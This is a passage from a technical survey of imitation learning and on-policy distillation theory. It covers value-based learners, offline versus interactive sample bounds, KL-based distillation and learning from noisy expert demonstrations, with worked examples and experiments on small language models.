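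A geometric example shows how the condition can fail. The expert aims at the point (−2, 2) in a plane and misses by random amounts with standard deviation 1 in each direction. A shot earns a reward if its second coordinate is positive. One learner can aim only at points whose first coordinate is zero, and another only at points whose two coordinates are equal. The closest they can get to the expert's target is (0, 2) and (0, 0), respectively, which earn rewards on 97.7% and 50% of shots. The second learner could do much better by aiming at (3, 3), but imitation favors (0, 0) because it is closer to the expert's target.

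Interaction would not help that learner. The KL divergence between two such distributions is the same in both directions, so behavior cloning with unlimited data would choose the same two points. The condition therefore describes when the expert is a useful teacher for a given learner, and interaction helps only if it makes the expert's preferences easier to discover.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated their bound for the two 7-billion-parameter experts in their distillation experiment. The expert that produced the better learner had the smaller bound at every ε. But computing the estimate requires knowing whether the learner's answers are correct, so it can't help someone without access to rewards choose an expert in advance. Their finite-sample guarantee also requires the learner's initial model to give good answers reasonably often.

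### Representing values instead of actions

For learners that can't represent the expert's policy, *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* instead assumes only that the learner has a class 𝒬 of candidate value functions that contains the expert's Q function. This function gives the expected remaining reward after each action.

Representing the expert's Q function can be much easier than representing its actions. Suppose a machine has four buttons, two of which give a reward, and a panel of 20 lamps that don't affect what the buttons do. The expert chooses between the two good buttons according to the pattern of the lamps. There are about a million patterns, so a class containing every such expert has 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ policies, and log|Π| is about 727,000. But all of these experts have the same Q function.

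The paper's algorithm, OVI, learns the rule for one step at a time:

1. Run the rules learned so far up to step h, and ask the expert what to do there.
2. Find the candidate value function that most favors the expert's answers over the current rule for step h.
3. Make the actions that this function rates highly more likely, and return to the previous step with the new rule.
4. After enough repetitions, fix the average of these rules as the policy for step h and move on.

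When OVI ends, no function in 𝒬 assigns the expert's answers a much higher value on average than the learner's actions in the states the learner visits. This includes the true Q function, so by the performance difference lemma the gap between the expert's and the learner's performance is small, even though OVI never identifies the true function.

To reach a gap of ε with probability at least 1 − δ, OVI needs a number of expert queries of order

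H⁵R⁴ log A · log(|𝒬|/δ)/ε⁴,

ignoring further logarithms, where A is the number of actions. The size of the policy class does not appear. For H = 100, R = 1, four actions, 1,000 candidate value functions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, this comes to about 10¹⁵. A variant needs H³R² log(|𝒬|/δ)/ε² queries, or about a billion, but it still has to run a very large number of practice episodes. Behavior cloning would need only about 200 demonstrations if the expert were deterministic and belonged to a class of 1,000 policies. The theorem establishes that a good value class can be enough, but its dependence on H is far worse than that of policy-based methods, and nobody knows whether this is unavoidable.

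A class containing the true reward function would not be enough. Even when the task has only two steps, the reward is known and the learner has access to the expert, the number of interactions needed can grow with the number of states, because the reward function, unlike the Q function, does not contain information about which actions lead to the rewarding states.

### What offline learners have to pay

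Without queries, a good value class helps much less. Suppose a shift begins with a choice between a green and a red button. Green leads to an easy station, where every button gives one unit of reward. Red leads to a hard station, where only one of two buttons does. The expert knows which one, so both first choices have the same value for the expert, but the expert always presses green.

A learner that chooses only by value has no basis for preferring green, so it presses red half the time. It errs at the hard station half the time and loses 1/4 of a unit on average, however many demonstrations it gets. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* proves the same lower bound of 1/4 for a broad class of offline methods that derive their policies from value functions, using a problem with three states and two candidate value functions.

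Behavior cloning would avoid this loss by copying the green press. But suppose there are 1,000 equally likely starting states, and the button that leads to the easy station varies among them without a pattern. With 1,000 demonstrations, the learner has seen no expert choice in about 37% of the starting states and loses about 0.09 units on average. An interactive learner needs one answer from the expert, at the hard station. After that, either button is a safe first choice in every starting state.

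The paper's general result is that any offline learner may need at least order

min(S, log|ℱ|)/ε

demonstrations, where S is the number of states and ℱ is the family of possible environments, each with its own optimal expert. This holds with only two steps and two candidate value functions. Offline methods can do better if the expert's demonstrations cover the state space well enough, but experts who are good at a task often avoid the states where guidance would be most useful.

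### Small networks imitating larger ones

The paper tested OVI on four simulated control tasks. The expert network had two hidden layers of 64 units each, and the learners had two layers of 2 to 64 units. Offline methods received 10 expert trajectories, and interactive methods received 10 rounds of labels on their own trajectories. Each result is an average over 50 random seeds.

With 64 units per layer, behavior cloning and DAgger performed well on all four tasks, but both got worse as the learner's network shrank. OVI did best across the range of sizes and still performed well with only two units per layer. SPOIL, an offline method based on value functions, generally deteriorated faster than OVI, especially on CartPole and Acrobot.

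These results fit the theory, but the experiments used a simpler version of OVI than the theorem does, with one policy for all steps. Network width is also only a rough measure of what a learner can represent. In the theorem's version, the final policy combines many value functions, so it can be more complex than any one of the networks that represent them.

A separate experiment on an artificial problem showed more directly that OVI and DAgger learn in different ways. OVI's performance gap fell faster than DAgger's, but the total variation distance between OVI's trajectories and the expert's stayed constant, so OVI learned to earn the same reward as the expert without learning to act like it.

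### Full distributions or sampled actions

When the expert is a language model, it can provide the probability of every possible next token or only of the one that appears in the text. Liu and colleagues study how much this difference matters, and whether the expert or the learner should generate the text.

Their learner minimizes the reverse KL divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the learner's probability for a trajectory to the expert's, averaged over the learner's own trajectories. The forward version, which is the objective of behavior cloning, heavily penalizes a learner for leaving out anything the expert does. The reverse version instead penalizes behavior that is unlikely under the expert, so a small model can concentrate on the part of the expert's behavior that it can reproduce.

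Suppose no candidate policy makes any trajectory more than eᵇ times as likely as the expert does, with b greater than 1. The guarantees have the form

divergence ≤ C × (lowest divergence in the class) + K log(|Π|/δ)/N.

Here N counts complete episodes, whoever produced them, and m is the smallest of the number of actions A, the number of policies |Π| and eᵇ. Up to constants, the estimation factor K is:

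| Source of the trajectories | Expert reveals all action probabilities | Expert reveals only the chosen action's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Expert (offline) | b | b |
| Learner (online) | b | at least b × m/(1 + log m) |

In the three cases where K is of order b, C is also of order b, and no method can achieve a smaller order for C while keeping K that small. With 1,000 actions, at least 1,000 policies and b = 10, online learning from single probabilities needs about 126 times as many episodes, ignoring constants.

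This is because expert trajectories reveal what the expert prefers, even when the expert's full distribution is hidden. Suppose the expert presses one of 1,000 buttons half the time and spreads the other half evenly over the rest. A learner that watches the expert and sees the probability of each press needs two presses on average to find the favorite. A learner that tries buttons itself and sees only the expert's probability for each one needs about 500 attempts. If the expert reveals its full distribution, the learner needs only one query.

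The usual training objectives can fail even when the learner has the full distribution. Many on-policy methods compare policies by their average divergence from the expert in states that earlier versions of the learner visited. Liu and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which a bad policy often visits a state where the good policy would do badly. The good policy almost never reaches that state, but the training objective still penalizes it for what it would do there. With constant probability, the learner starts with the bad policy and never switches.

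Their online algorithm gives less weight to states that the candidate would visit less often than the policy that generated the data, and caps the total loss from each episode at 1. With expert trajectories and full distributions, the cap alone is enough. Without the cap, C can be of order b² instead of b, up to logarithmic factors, because a few episodes with very large losses can dominate the comparison.

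All of these guarantees can depend on the horizon. If the learner can make each action up to e^0.1 times as likely as the expert does, b can be as large as 0.1H, or 10 for 100 steps. A guarantee on reverse KL divergence is also of little use for bounding lost reward when the mismatch is large. On the exam with three answers, the best learner policy scores 100%, but its reverse KL divergence from the expert is log 100 = 4.6, which gives a bound on lost reward larger than the maximum score. A useful reward guarantee in this case requires an assumption about how the expert's preferences relate to the reward, such as the one that Zhang and colleagues use.

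## Noisy demonstrations

Sometimes the learner can represent a good policy but the recordings contain mistakes. People mistype, and a language model that samples its words at random occasionally picks a bad one. Sriraman and colleagues model such data with a clean expert whom the learner never observes directly. At each step, the recorded expert follows the clean expert's policy with probability 1 − η. Otherwise it draws its action from a corruption policy ν:

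noisy expert = (1 − η) × clean expert + η × ν.

The recorded expert executes the action it draws, so a bad action also changes the states that follow. The performance gap is now the clean expert's expected reward minus the learner's, so the learner has to do better than the policy that produced its data. We assume for now that the learner knows η and ν and that its policy class contains the clean expert.

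### One bad action can hide the rest of the episode

Suppose a machine must run for 100 minutes. In each of the first 99 minutes, pressing green keeps it running, and pressing any other button trips a breaker that ends the run. In the last minute, only one of green and red releases the finished product, which earns a reward of 1, and the learner has to find out which. The corruption policy presses a black button in each of the first 99 minutes and picks green or red with equal probability in the last.

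The learner could answer the question from one clean recording. But with η = 0.05, the recorded expert reaches the last minute in only 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.6% of runs. There is a 54% chance that none of 100 recordings gets that far, in which case the learner has to guess, so its expected gap is at least 0.27. With η = 0.1, about one run in 34,000 reaches the last minute.

Behavior cloning's usual guarantee still holds if the target is the noisy expert. But that expert earns a reward of about 0.006 per run, while the clean expert earns 1.

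### The exponential offline bound

An offline learner can allow for the noise by picking the policy whose noisy version makes the recordings most probable. As with clean demonstrations, the squared Hellinger distance D² between the learned policy's and the expert's noisy trajectory distributions is then at most of order log(|Π|/δ)/N, with no factor of H. However, the clean policies can be far apart even when their noisy versions are close.

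Sriraman and colleagues compare the two distances by working backward from the last step. From any state, the distance between two policies' remaining trajectories has two parts: the difference in the current action, and the difference in everything later, weighted by how much the two action distributions overlap. Noise can shrink that weight by a factor of 1 − η at every step. It can also shrink the difference in a single action by a factor of order (1 − η)². With probability at least 1 − δ and up to constants, this gives

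D²(learner, clean expert) ≤ (1 + ηκ)(1 − η)^(−H−2) × log(|Π|/δ)/N.

The number κ describes how well the noise can hide rare actions, and it equals 1 when all policies are deterministic. The factor (1 − η)^(−H−2) takes these values:

| η | H = 100 | H = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| 0.05 | 187 | 32,000 |
| 0.1 | 46,000 | 1.7 billion |

Noise adds little to the number of demonstrations needed as long as ηH, the expected number of corrupted steps per episode, is at most about 1. Above that, the number needed rises very quickly.

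No offline method can avoid this. On the machine, the distance between the noisy recordings of the two versions is at most of order (1 − η)^(H+1), so telling them apart takes at least order (1 − η)^(−H−1) recordings. For an error of D² = ε, Sriraman and colleagues prove that every offline learner needs, on some problem with only two policies, at least order

ηκ/((1 − η)^(H+1) × ε)

demonstrations. Their proof requires ε to be very small, below about 10⁻³² for κ = 1 and H = 100. For deterministic policies, a simple change to the example removes this restriction. If only a fraction of order ε of all episodes use the machine and the others are trivial, the requirement is of order 1/((1 − η)^(H+1) × ε) for ordinary values of ε too.

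Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) had already proved an exponential lower bound for a related model in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*. In their model, the clean policy takes the noisy expert's most likely action in each state. In their construction, offline learners need on the order of 2ᴴ demonstrations, even though the most likely action is always more likely than any other by a clear margin. The bound also applies to methods like AggreVaTe, which judge an action by letting the expert finish the episode, because the noisy expert seldom finishes it well.

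### Querying the noisy expert

An interactive learner can run the machine itself. It presses green for 99 minutes and asks the expert only in the last minute. Each answer is right with probability 97.5%, so the majority of three answers is right 99.8% of the time. The expert is as noisy as before, but the learner doesn't have to execute each answer, so a wrong answer no longer ends the run.

The general argument has the same structure. Let the learner choose the actions that move the environment, and let the noisy expert label each state it visits. Then, up to constants:

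1. The distance between the clean expert's and the learner's trajectories is at most the sum of the distances between their actions, averaged over the learner's states.
2. Removing the noise increases each of those distances by a factor of at most (1 + ηκ)/(1 − η)².
3. The squared Hellinger distance is at most the KL divergence, and KL divergences add up over the steps. The total is the divergence between the expert's noisy labels and the labels that a noisy version of the learner would give.

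The noise now contributes a single factor of (1 − η)², instead of a factor of 1 − η at every step. For η = 0.1 and κ = 1, the multiplier is about 1.4 for any horizon.

To make this divergence small, Sriraman and colleagues propose an algorithm called NAIL. It starts with equal weights on all policies in the class and repeats three steps for N episodes:

1. Run the weighted average of the policies for one episode.
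2. Ask the noisy expert for an action in every state visited.
3. Multiply each policy's weight by the probability that its noisy version gives to all H answers, raised to the power 1/H.

At the end it picks one of the N averaged policies at random. For any clean expert and any known noise, the expected D² is at most of order

H/(1 − η) × √(log|Π|/N).

Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of H² log|Π|/((1 − η)²ε²) episodes. Every interactive learner needs at least order ηH/((1 − η)²ε²) episodes on some problem with two policies, so the bounds still differ by a factor of H, besides their dependence on η. The paper often calls D² regret, but if the clean expert randomizes, guaranteeing a given performance gap takes many more episodes than reaching the same value of D².

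### When the horizon drops out

Whether H can disappear depends on κ. κ must be large enough that, in every state, ν gives each action that the clean expert or a candidate policy can take at most κ times the sum of the probabilities those two policies give it. For deterministic policies that sum is at least 1, so κ = 1 always works.

Rare actions need a larger κ because noise makes them hard to detect. Suppose the clean expert always presses green, a candidate presses red 1% of the time, and with probability η = 0.1 noise replaces the action with one of the two at random. D² is 0.01 between the clean policies and 0.0004 between the noisy ones. If the candidate presses red only 0.1% of the time, the clean D² falls by a factor of 10 but the noisy D² falls by a factor of nearly 100, and the smallest possible κ rises from 50 to 500. Even in one-step problems, every learner needs at least order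 ηκ/((1 − η)²ε) episodes in the worst case.

For bounded κ, a second algorithm, NEIL, removes H altogether. It runs each candidate policy separately, queries the noisy expert along the way, and discards the candidate if some other policy explains the answers much better. Its error is at most of order

(1 + ηκ)/(1 − η)² × |Π| log(|Π|/δ)/N.

Testing policies one at a time makes the bound linear in |Π| instead of logarithmic, which makes it useless for neural networks. It is an open question whether any learner can avoid both the factor of H and the factor of |Π| assuming only that κ is bounded.

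### Unknown noise

A learner that doesn't know η and ν may be unable to identify the clean expert. Suppose the recorded expert presses green 90% of the time and red 10%. The red presses may be mistakes, or the clean expert may also press red 10% of the time, and more answers can't show which is true.

Sriraman and colleagues therefore assume that the clean expert is deterministic, that η is at most α, and that ν gives no single action a probability above ρ. If α(1 + ρ) is below 1, the clean action is always the expert's most common answer. The noise can be very heavy if it is spread over many actions. For example, α can be 0.9 if ρ is 0.01.

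Their algorithm for this case, NAILGUN, takes the action in each state whose supporting policies have the most total weight, and it increases a policy's weight by a fixed factor for every answer that the policy matches. Whenever the learner departs from the clean expert, at least half of the weight is on policies that disagree with the clean expert somewhere in that episode. On average, those policies lose a constant share of their weight relative to the clean expert, which limits the number of episodes in which the learner makes a mistake. With 1,000 policies and α = ρ = 0.1, the proof implies an average of at most about 19 such episodes in training, regardless of how long the episodes are or how many the learner runs. The expected error is of order log|Π|/((1 − α(1 + ρ))²N).

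The next table shows how many episodes these guarantees require for D² = 0.01 with 1,000 deterministic policies and η = 0.1, leaving out constants and the dependence on δ. For NAILGUN, α = ρ = 0.1.

| Method | H = 100 | H = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, known noise | 35 million | 1.3 trillion |
| NAIL, known noise | 850 million | 3.4 billion |
| NEIL, known noise | 940,000 | 940,000 |
| NAILGUN, unknown noise | 870 | 870 |

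At 100 steps, the exponential guarantee is still better than NAIL's polynomial one. NAILGUN needs the fewest episodes, even though it is given less information about the noise, because it relies on the clean expert being deterministic. NAIL's guarantee is mainly useful for clean experts that randomize.

### Experiments on addition and school mathematics

Sriraman and colleagues tested the idea on two text tasks with three random seeds. They compared behavior cloning with standard on-policy distillation and with versions inspired by NAIL, which train by ordinary gradient descent instead of reweighting a list of policies. Standard distillation samples the learner's text at random, while the NAIL versions always choose the learner's most likely next token. Each interactive method had a version using the forward KL divergence and another using the reverse.

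In the first task, a one-layer transformer added 31 numbers modulo 7 and wrote down every running sum. The clean expert was almost perfect. With η = 0.2, the noisy expert replaced a running sum with a random digit one time in five. After its first wrong sum, all its later sums were random, so only about 0.3% of its recordings were entirely correct. Both NAIL versions reached perfect accuracy, while behavior cloning and both forms of standard distillation learned nothing useful from 3 million examples. With clean recordings, behavior cloning learned fastest.

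Interaction alone was therefore not enough. In this task, the expert also answers at random once the learner's own text contains an error, and randomly sampled text soon contains one. The expert did this even at η = 0, where the forward form of standard distillation stayed near chance. This noise is harsher than independent mistakes, and it favors a learner that writes cautiously. In further tests with shorter sums and lower noise, behavior cloning sometimes learned faster from slightly noisy data than from clean data.

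The second task was GSM8K, with 400,000 training questions. The expert was a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and the learner was a Gemma 3 model with 270 million. The "clean" expert sampled at temperature 1 and answered 59.9% of the test questions correctly. The "noisy" expert sampled at temperature 4, which makes unlikely tokens much more common, and answered none correctly. With the clean expert, every interactive method beat behavior cloning, and the forward versions reached about 40%. The smaller model probably can't represent the larger one, which may explain part of that difference.

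With the noisy expert, behavior cloning and standard distillation failed completely. According to the main text, only the reverse version of NAIL remained effective, but the appendix reports that both versions passed the learner's initial 9.1%. An expert with no correct answers can still teach the learner because its probabilities can still favor the right token. Suppose a token has a probability of 99% at temperature 1 and 10,000 others share the rest equally. At temperature 4 its probability is only 0.3%, but it is still about 30 times as likely as any other. Unlike behavior cloning on sampled text, the reverse methods also receive the expert's probabilities, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of interaction.

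### How well the model fits real noise

The exponential bound depends on noise that does lasting damage. If the expert on the machine always executed the clean action and only the written record contained errors, every recording would reach the last minute and a few would suffice. A few would also suffice if the expert could restart the machine straight after a bad press. In many games, a random move does limited harm. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) tested an imitation method on BeamRider while random actions replaced between 1% and 50% of the chosen ones, and the method beat the expert at every noise level. The method also explores the game, so the offline bound does not apply to it, but the result shows that noisy demonstrations can still be useful.

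The number of demonstrations needed depends on the learner's goal as well as the noise. A learner that only has to match the recorded behavior can treat the mistakes as part of a random expert's policy, and Foster and colleagues' guarantee for such experts has no exponential factor. Trying to recover the expert's behavior without the mistakes is natural when the mistakes are typos, but less so when nobody can say which actions were mistakes. The assumption that the noise is known also holds only in some settings, such as when someone sets a language model's temperature, and usually fails for human demonstrations.

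The model also assumes that the expert's answers are equally reliable everywhere, including in states that only a poor learner would reach. In *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, Di, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the theory does not directly explain why on-policy distillation is fragile in practice, and cite evidence that the expert's guidance becomes less effective as the learner's text gets longer. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) addresses this by training on short stretches of the learner's text first and gradually lengthening them. *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) analyzes noise that can grow in states the expert would rarely reach.

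Sekhari and colleagues' interactive algorithm handles part of this problem. It needs a clear margin only in states that the clean expert would visit, so a driver who gives poor advice about emergencies can still teach ordinary driving. If the margin in those states is at least m, the average gap over N episodes is at most of order H²log|ℱ|/(m²N), ignoring other logarithmic factors, where ℱ is the set of candidate models for each step.

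Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, measured how reliable the expert's feedback is for a 1.7-billion-parameter learner. They took one correct and one incorrect answer from the learner to each of 500 mathematics questions, and checked whether the expert's signal raised the probability of correct final answers and lowered that of incorrect ones. The signal had the wrong sign in 30.6% of cases with a 4-billion-parameter expert and 50.6% with a 235-billion-parameter expert, which lowered the probability of almost every final answer, right or wrong. These rates are not estimates of η, because the signal compares the two models' probabilities. For example, it lowers the probability of a correct answer if the expert gives that answer 90% and the learner gives it 95%.

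Ding and Zhang trained the learner on all of its answers, only those with a wrong-signed signal, or only the others, and it improved about equally in each case. Without any expert, a fixed penalty on the learner's least likely tokens worked about as well as standard distillation. Most of the benefit of training on the learner's own text in that experiment seems to have come from making it avoid its own unlikely choices, which differs from recovering a clean expert's policy.
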